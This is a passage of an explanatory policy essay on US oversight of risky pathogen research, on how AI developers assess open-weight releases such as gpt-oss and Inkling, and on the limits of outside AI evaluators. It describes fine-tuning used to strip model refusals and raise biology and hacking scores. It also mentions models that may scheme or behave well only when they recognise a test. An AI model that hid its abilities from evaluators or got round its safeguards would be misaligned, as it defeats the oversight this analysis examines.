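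If a researcher declares a possible risk, she prepares a short risk-benefit analysis with her university's review committee. The committee needs at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work. The policy encourages, but doesn't require, the university to include people from the local community.

The funding agency then checks the researcher's declaration. If it is considering funding the project, it asks her and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment out of the banned category. For instance, she might use a weakened virus that cannot spread beyond the first cells it infects.

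The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) receives these documents and can ask for more. Its members must cover a wide range of fields, including microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies can also contribute information. The body should send its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The policy allows funding only after the review, so a late recommendation delays the project. Late FDA decisions have delayed drugs in the same way since 1962.

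Agency heads can ask for a 30-day review if the research is needed in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security. They must first consult two senior White House officials. The policy also limits this faster route to research whose potential benefits exceed its potential risks, so the agency has to judge the central question before the independent body does.

### Checking the projects nobody declared

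The new body may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative declarations each year, so it does not depend entirely on referrals, as the 2017 panel did.

Suppose agencies consider 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are potentially dangerous. Researchers declare 12 of these, and the agencies find four of the other eight. If the body audits a quarter of the remaining declarations, it will on average look at one of the four projects that everyone missed. The chance that it looks at none of them is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. If it audits 5 per cent, that chance rises to about 81 per cent.

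Even an audit that misses most of these projects can be useful. If the body finds one among the roughly 246 declarations it examines, it can estimate that about four slipped through in total, and investigate why. Nobody could estimate this from the four projects that NIH referred under the old framework. But the body may audit at most 25 per cent of declarations, and the policy does not require it to audit any.

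The penalties make a false declaration risky even if an audit is unlikely. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which could expose them to a fraud claim. These penalties should deter lies, but they could also discourage honest researchers from permitted work that is close to what the rules prohibit, especially since a researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise an unexpected danger.

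### How independent the new body is

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) promises "independent, top-down assessments". Some of the policy supports that description. The reviewing body must name its members and confirm they have no conflicts of interest. It writes its own charter, procedures and criteria. It also serves the whole government, so an agency that disagrees with it cannot seek a more favorable panel elsewhere.

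The body's independence from the funders is much weaker. The US Government policy requires the funding agencies and other relevant departments to set it up, but does not specify who appoints the members, how long they serve or who can remove them, and does not give the body its own budget. Government officials may be members, and the policy does not expressly exclude officials of an agency whose grants the body reviews. The body's independence therefore depends heavily on whether it treats employment at NIH as a conflict of interest when it judges an NIH project.

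The funding agency also keeps the final decision, and the policy calls the body's conclusion a recommendation. An agency that funded a project after the body concluded it was in the banned category would seem to be breaking the policy, but the policy sets out no procedure for such a disagreement.

Publicity may put some pressure on the agencies. Each year the body must publish a report on its recommendations, leaving out information that could harm security or reveal business secrets. The agencies must also report each year to White House officials on the research the body has reviewed. If the public reports give only the recommendations, readers may not learn how often agencies ignored them.

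The applicant has considerable influence over the evidence because she helps to write the assessment. Unlike Merck with Vioxx, she has no bad results to hide, since she has not done the experiment yet. Her advantage is knowing more about the virus than most of the people reviewing her plans. The reviewers who know as much may be her collaborators or competitors, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude some of the best-informed ones.

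Clear criteria would leave reviewers less room to favour either side. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports tighter rules but welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, worries about the policy's flexibility and says agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

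RAND's approach seems better for a body whose independence is in doubt. If the criteria are vague, an agency can influence the result by choosing sympathetic members, and outsiders will struggle to show that the members decided wrongly. The criteria could still leave room for judgement in unusual cases if the body had to publish its reasons.

### Research without federal money

Although the ban applies only to federal funding, a university that receives federal life sciences money must look for risky projects that other sponsors pay for and report them each year to its main federal funder. The policy "strongly" encourages the university to prevent or stop dangerous ones. But the ITPRB reviews only projects that an agency is considering for federal funding, so a foundation could pay for an experiment that NIH is not allowed to fund.

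Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. A researcher can design a dangerous virus on a computer without breaking the policy, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies if she proposes to make the virus in a laboratory.

The United States already has one system of control that applies regardless of who funds the research. The Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS runs with the Department of Agriculture, regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens. It can refuse certain experiments, and it publishes how many it has approved and denied. But unlike the July policy, it covers only listed agents. It also isn't fully separate from research, because the CDC helps to run it and also studies pathogens.

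### Proposals for a separate regulator

Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, wants a regulator with wider authority. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes her essay as calling for a binding standard from "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it". She is especially concerned about research that is privately funded or done abroad.

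Chan's essay cites a review that found roughly 300 cases between 2000 and 2021 in which laboratory workers caught the germs they were studying. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. She also counts at least 53 laboratories at the highest safety level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. These figures are good evidence that containment can fail, but they cover pathogen research in general, so they do not show how often gain-of-function experiments cause accidents.

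Bills introduced in the Senate and House in March 2025 would make a narrower change. According to GAO, they would create an independent board to review high-risk life sciences research and approve federal funding for it. The board could therefore refuse funding, which the ITPRB cannot do.

| Arrangement | Who reviews the riskiest proposals | Who decides | Research without federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
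| 2017 framework | A panel in the funder's own department | The funding agency | Outside the review |
| July 2026 policy | A body that the funding agencies set up | The funding agency | Outside the review, but some universities must report it |
| Bills of March 2025 | An independent board | The board | Outside the board's funding decisions |
| Chan's proposal | A separate regulator | The regulator, under a binding standard | Inside the regulator's authority |

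A board created by statute would also be harder to abolish. The July policy replaced four earlier ones, issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and a later administration could replace it in the same way. In November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported that a group of federal agencies would explore further legislation and regulation, including for privately funded work.

Separating the regulator from the funder would remove the funder's incentive to approve its own programme. But it would not by itself produce better evidence about the experiments or settle the disagreement over their benefits. Chan's regulator would also have difficulty overseeing research abroad, where American law has limited reach and withdrawing American money may be the main way to influence a laboratory.

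### Delay and preparation for pandemics

Many scientists fear that the new review will stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy defines the research it restricts too broadly. It also worries about future outbreaks, as do experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

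The breadth is a reasonable concern. Researchers may need to know whether a virus can become resistant to a drug before doctors rely on it, yet making a virus resistant is one of the seven outcomes. Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm, and the policy expressly permits the development of essential medical products. Whether this protects useful research depends on how reviewers apply it, and they may fear being blamed for an outbreak more than blocking a study whose benefits would then go unseen.

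A three-month review would probably do little damage to a five-year project. The same delay could make a study useless during a fast-moving outbreak, which is why the 30-day route matters. The time needed to set up the system has so far been a bigger problem than the review itself, because NIH has kept the affected projects on hold since mid-2025.

Under the July policy, agencies had 90 days to create the ITPRB, until about 18 October 2026, and 120 days to issue guidance, until about 17 November. Another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH adopted the 120-day deadline in its July notice, and CIDRAP also reported that implementation would come in mid-November.

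It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the research as paused in early September, before both deadlines, and Harvard Medical School still listed the pause in November. Jones Day's entry on the policy, dated 17 November, mentions neither a working review body nor agency guidance, and no announcement of either has turned up. The pause ends only when both the review body and the guidance are in place, so if the agencies are late, researchers must wait even if their projects would pass review.

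## How AI developers decide to release open weights

Before publishing an open-weight model, a careful developer lists the model abilities it considers dangerous and sets a limit for each. Its staff test the finished model against those limits, and may retrain it to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They compare the results with those of models people can already download. An internal safety group then advises the executives, who decide whether to publish the weights and, if so, whether to release them at once or widen access in stages.

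Few developers publish enough to show whether they take all these steps. The fullest account comes from OpenAI, which released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

### The threshold for gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models and the company's safety tests. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, about what an ordinary laptop has.

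OpenAI first classified the larger model under its Preparedness Framework, which covers three categories of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. The unmodified model was below High in all three categories.

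That result is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open text models by fine-tuning them. They think developers can only hope to make this laborious.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. The company also investigated whether a hostile user could retrain the larger model until it reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

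### Retraining the model for harm

Developers had often estimated the danger of an open-weight model from how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They object that these tests measure the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They therefore used *worst-case fine-tuning*, retraining a model to estimate how dangerous a hostile user could make it.

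The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the successful ones.

The researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used public and private collections of biology questions to train a biology version that searched the web while it reasoned. In early experiments the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss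 to find them.

The table compares the retrained model with human experts and with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Task | Against experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert score of about 20% | Within the margin of error of all three |
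| Multiple-choice questions that need hands-on or obscure knowledge | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Below the expert score of 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Better than all three by more than chance would explain |

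The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 that could also search the web.

Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of it. The expensive part of the training did not make the model as good as an expert at finding mistakes in protocols, a skill an amateur would badly need.

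For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Retraining raised gpt-oss's score on those only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three points below o3. The researchers also tested both models on five simulated networks where an attacker had to carry out a whole operation, and neither succeeded without help.

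Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained it heavily in such general skills, so extra hacking practice added little. An attacker could let the model try again, but the researchers estimated that solving three-quarters of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed.

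### From test scores to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, since on most tests at least one existing model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small and wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They describe a wider decision process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. Much less is public about how the executives weighed these factors than about the test results.

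The first conclusion relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High, so a model that scored no better should be below High too. But in July 2025 OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the retrained gpt-oss was not far from a threshold that the company's own products had just crossed. OpenAI could also monitor o3 users and cut them off, which it cannot do with gpt-oss.

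The second conclusion depended on what other companies had released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better than R1. Partway through the assessment, Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them good enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. If OpenAI had finished the assessment a month or two earlier, the same model would have seemed to add more risk.

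OpenAI was right to update the comparison, because an attacker could download the new models too. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and gave it web search but, in its own tests, did neither for the open competitors. It therefore probably underestimated how dangerous the competitors could become and overestimated the difference between them and gpt-oss.

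Other features of the study could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small and contained no real examples of undiscovered software flaws. The researchers gave the model only simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They also concentrated on one way of changing a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists others that a worst-case analysis should cover, including merging a model with another and editing its weights directly.

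OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation group METR (2025), to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it did not ask them to repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do so.

OpenAI then published the weights without safeguards designed to resist tampering, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed soon appeared, and Casper and colleagues counted over three million monthly downloads of the larger model. OpenAI had expected people to remove the refusals and had tested a version without them. The case for the release therefore rests almost entirely on the fine-tuning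 study. If the study missed a dangerous ability, OpenAI has no other protection against its misuse.

OpenAI's decision to release open weights looks reasonable on the evidence available in August 2025. Stronger closed models existed, other open models were close behind, and none of the models tested could carry out a complete cyberattack without help. OpenAI also published enough detail for others to find faults in its reasoning.

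### Inkling and access in stages

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports three kinds of tests. Staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. They also tested ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

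Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general violations of Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable people about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. Apollo Research looked for signs that it might scheme, sabotage work or behave differently when it recognised a test. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise risk beyond that of existing open models or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

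Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered versions provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. OpenAI did the same kind of fine-tuning on gpt-oss but also tried to teach it more biology and hacking, which is a harder test of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Thinking Machines' summary doesn't mention such training and gives no scores, so readers have to trust the company's judgement that the models were "comparable".

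The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition, because two models with the same score on a biology test may differ greatly in how much they help an amateur if only one of them accepts photographs of a failed experiment.

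Thinking Machines also proposes to widen access to models in stages. It might first give selected organisations monitored access over the internet, so that they can look for weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public could use it under monitoring before the company decided whether to publish the weights. Until the weights were published, the company could withdraw access if it found a problem.

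At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported, so publication would not be automatic. The company promises a more detailed framework but has not yet decided what evidence should justify the next step, how much uncertainty to accept, or how to measure whether society is ready. For now, the policy describes a careful process but lets the company judge for itself whether it has been careful enough.

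A developer might also make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Thinking Machines cites early experiments in which this reduced harmful knowledge and left other abilities intact. But OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and the model still scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. A developer therefore still has to test the finished model to find out whether filtering worked.

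### What other developers disclose

In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to account for the special risks of open-weight models when evaluating them. They then examined 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

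A review of this kind can count only the tests outsiders can find, and a developer may run more than it discloses. A model that fails the criteria is also not necessarily dangerous, since many of the 37 families may be too weak to help a serious attacker. But if a developer discloses no tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped them because the model was harmless or because it did not want to know the results.

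Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported worst-case fine-tuning tests before release, though they wrote before Thinking Machines described its study. This suggests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the French company Mistral had not reported such tests. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. These companies may have run private tests, and their executives may have had good reasons to think the releases were safe, but outsiders cannot tell what thresholds they used, if any, or who made the final decision.

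Meta's practice has been public for longer, but Wallace and colleagues' example of its testing is from 2024, when Meta reported how often Llama 3 refused unsafe requests. That example is a poor guide to how Meta judges its newer open models. Those judgments matter because, as MacCarthy (2026) observes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the American government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, including Meta's.

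Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has released models that are close to the best closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

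Refusals may still stop a casual user who would not bother to remove them from an open model. Releasing a model without refusals removes that obstacle, so the evaluation suggests that Z.ai gave little weight to misuse by casual users. It does not show whether Z.ai estimated what a skilled attacker could do.

### Choices that can change the answer

Even a developer that runs every test must decide what the results mean, and its choices can change the outcome.

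A developer first chooses a threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biology covers meaningful help to novices who want to make known threats. A model that saved an experienced virologist six months of work might not meet it, though such a person could do more harm than many novices. No exam score corresponds exactly to "meaningful" help, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to interpret the scores. If the company wants to release the model, it can accept a doubtful result as good enough without changing the written threshold.

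A developer also chooses which kinds of misuse to study in depth. OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss to be better at speeding up AI research, because it thought the model was far from High capability in that area and that a little extra training would not change this. This was probably right for a model that failed at simpler long tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines used worst-case fine-tuning to study more common harms such as fraud. Studying only weapons and hacking would also miss harms such as synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images.

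Developers also choose the baseline against which they measure a model's added risk, and that baseline changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports. In August 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated attack without help. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A model that adds no risk beyond that of GLM 5.3 might have looked alarming a year earlier.

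Developers also decide whether to assess the benefits of a release. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 in tests of health conversations, and suggested that open models could be especially useful for health care where money is short or privacy matters. But neither of the two questions it investigated before the release concerned benefits. Thinking Machines argues that open models spread control over AI and let people inspect the choices made in training, but it does not estimate how much Inkling would contribute to either.

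A test that considers only risk can lead a developer to release a model that does net harm or withhold one that would do net good. Suppose a developer withholds any model with an expected harm above 10. It would release a model with a benefit of 5 and a harm of 8, which leaves society worse off by 3. It would also withhold a model with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 30, which would have left society better off by 70. The FDA avoids the first mistake by requiring proof that a drug works.

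Some benefits of open weights can be measured. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assessed papers in which researchers fine-tuned models or examined their internal workings, and found that most of them required access to the weights. A developer could estimate how many such projects its new model would make possible and how many could use an existing model. These estimates would be rough, but estimates of risk are also rough.

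### The ratchet

A developer that judges a release by marginal risk will usually accept a small increase over existing open models. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would "significantly" advance the frontier, and Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add "material" risk. Neither company gave a number. Suppose every developer allows an increase of up to 5 per cent over the riskiest open model available.

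If that model has a risk of 100, the next release may reach 105, and its developer can truthfully call the increase small. The following developer compares its model with the new one, so its model may reach 105 × 1.05, or 110.25. If each release adds the full 5 per cent, the risk after *n* releases is 100 × 1.05ⁿ. After ten releases it is about 163, a rise of 63 per cent, although no developer added more than 5 per cent.

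| Allowed increase per release | Total after 5 releases | Total after 10 | Total after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% | 165% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% |

Most releases would not use the whole allowance, because most open models are weaker than the best one. But developers release open models often. The RAND review covered 37 families in 16 months. If one in three used the full 5 per cent, ten such increases would take about 13 months. Developers might not notice the increases, since some test scores in OpenAI's study had margins of error several points wide.

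Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without a clear jump at any one release, and recommended considering absolute risk as well. A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop this gradual increase. If developers set the limit at 150 in the example, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth, at 155, would not.

OpenAI included a fixed limit in its review of gpt-oss by assessing whether the model could reach its High capability threshold, regardless of what competitors had released. Thinking Machines' published case for Inkling relied mainly on comparison with other open models, and the company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. A fixed limit works only if developers keep to it, and some safety frameworks let a company relax its requirements after a competitor's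 release.

### When refusal prevents little

The best argument for judging models by marginal risk is that withholding a model no riskier than its competitors prevents very little harm. The same argument supports the competitor clauses in safety frameworks. In the example, withholding the first new model would keep the risk at 100 instead of letting it rise to 105, but the developer's users would lose the model's benefits.

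American developers have a particular reason to make this argument. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the lead, on a mix of measures including downloads, use and performance. An American company that withheld its model would therefore leave many users with a Chinese one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that domestic rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

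The argument is sound if the new model is no worse, but it also weakens the case for releasing it. If an attacker can easily switch to Kimi K2, so can a hospital or a start-up. A developer that counts only the harm its model adds to that of existing models should also count only the benefit it adds. That benefit may still justify release, for example if the model is cheaper to run or better in some languages.

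The argument also does not apply to a model that would be clearly ahead of every other open one. If its developer keeps the weights private, attackers have to wait until someone else publishes a comparable model. At the recent pace this might take only a few months, but software companies could use the time to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

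## Outside evaluation without the power to refuse

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, to check its worst-case tests. METR could criticise the tests but could not stop the release. Most outside evaluation of AI works this way, so its value depends on how freely the evaluator can look for problems and tell people about them.

Five tests help to judge an evaluator's independence:

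- who appoints it;
- who pays it;
- what it may see;
- whether it may publish what it finds;
- what follows from a negative finding.

A developer that appoints its own evaluator can pick a more lenient one next time. The evaluator faces similar pressure if the developer pays it and can stop. The FDA also depends partly on fees from the companies it regulates, but those fees are mandatory, and a company that dislikes a decision can't take its money to another agency. An evaluator with limited access may miss a danger, or may find one and be barred from publishing it. Even publishing it may achieve nothing if the developer is free to carry on.

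### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI chose METR for the review and decided what it should cover. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, but some decline. METR declines payment, according to its *Featured Research*, although it accepts access to models and free use of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

OpenAI first sent the reviewers an early draft of its paper on worst-case fine-tuning, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had retrained in the same way. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, but did not retrain gpt-oss themselves.

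OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. Even a serious flaw was therefore out of scope if it needed two months' work. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than its own scenario assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

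METR made 17 recommendations, six of them marked highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. Some of them were important. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, was important evidence that a model was still below the company's "High" threshold. METR asked for further checks on this test and for training on material more similar to it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also added the requested training material, a set of protocols with deliberate errors.

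OpenAI did not fully meet the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI measured the danger, but not whether the result crossed a limit fixed in advance.

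METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, in the discussion of the missing criteria, compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. Readers therefore lost some evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied.

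Such restrictions are normal in OpenAI's contracts. The excerpts it has published require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything and classify the evaluator's results from unreleased models as confidential. The terms of the contract are also confidential.

METR also stated that it had not evaluated the merits of releasing the weights, so citing its review as an endorsement of the release would misrepresent it. The review does support the claim that OpenAI tested gpt-oss fairly thoroughly.

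### How limited access can mislead

An evaluator can honestly report that it found no danger when it lacked the means to find any. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access: to the model, to information about it, and to enough time to evaluate it.

An evaluator with *black-box* access can only send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it on their own data. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal states and control how it is retrained.

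Black-box testing can miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses prompts that would reveal it or because the evaluator asks the wrong questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. An evaluator limited to 500 prompts has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. With 5,000 prompts, that chance falls below 1 per cent. The evaluator's ability to fine-tune the model matters even more for open-weight models, because users will be able to remove the refusals that reassured the evaluator.

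Evaluators also need information to interpret their results. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because an instruction from the developer stops it, or because the evaluator gave it poor tools. It may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, raised this concern about the low rate of deception it saw in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer's own test records might settle such questions. In one evaluation, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

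Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

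These limits affect how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and evaluators never raise false alarms. With good access they catch 80 of the 100, so 920 models get a clean report and 20 of those, about 2 per cent, are dangerous. With poor access they catch only 30, so 970 models get a clean report and 70 of those, about 7 per cent, are dangerous. A clean report based on poor access lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 7, but it may look much the same as one based on good access to a reader who doesn't know what access the evaluators had.

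Developers have reasons to restrict access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and staff who supervise a review have less time for other work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly deal with these problems by borrowing practices from other industries, such as having evaluators work on site or giving them accounts that expire. Those measures seem a manageable burden for a company about to publish a model it can never withdraw.

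### Government testers

Government institutes depend less on developers for appointment and payment. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hire their own staff and spend public money. A developer cannot replace them with a friendlier institute. But the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, so CAISI may face political pressure even though no developer pays it.

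Both institutes still test unreleased models only by agreement with the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both, as well as METR, Apollo and a third private evaluator. It gave outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. OpenAI reports their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so it decides which ones to include.

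Neither institute can order a developer to hold back a model. A bad result may still carry more weight from a government, which can pass laws later, than from a charity. But the British institute, though publicly funded, had no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic would give a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how it trains them. In the pledge, quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

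Later that month, President Trump presented the voluntary White House accord, which encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That could mean a team with months of access or a consultant who visits once a year. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, notes that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

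State law has similar gaps. California's law on catastrophic risk assessments also requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in those assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore negotiated their own terms. The table compares three of the resulting arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
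|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, due to start in early December |
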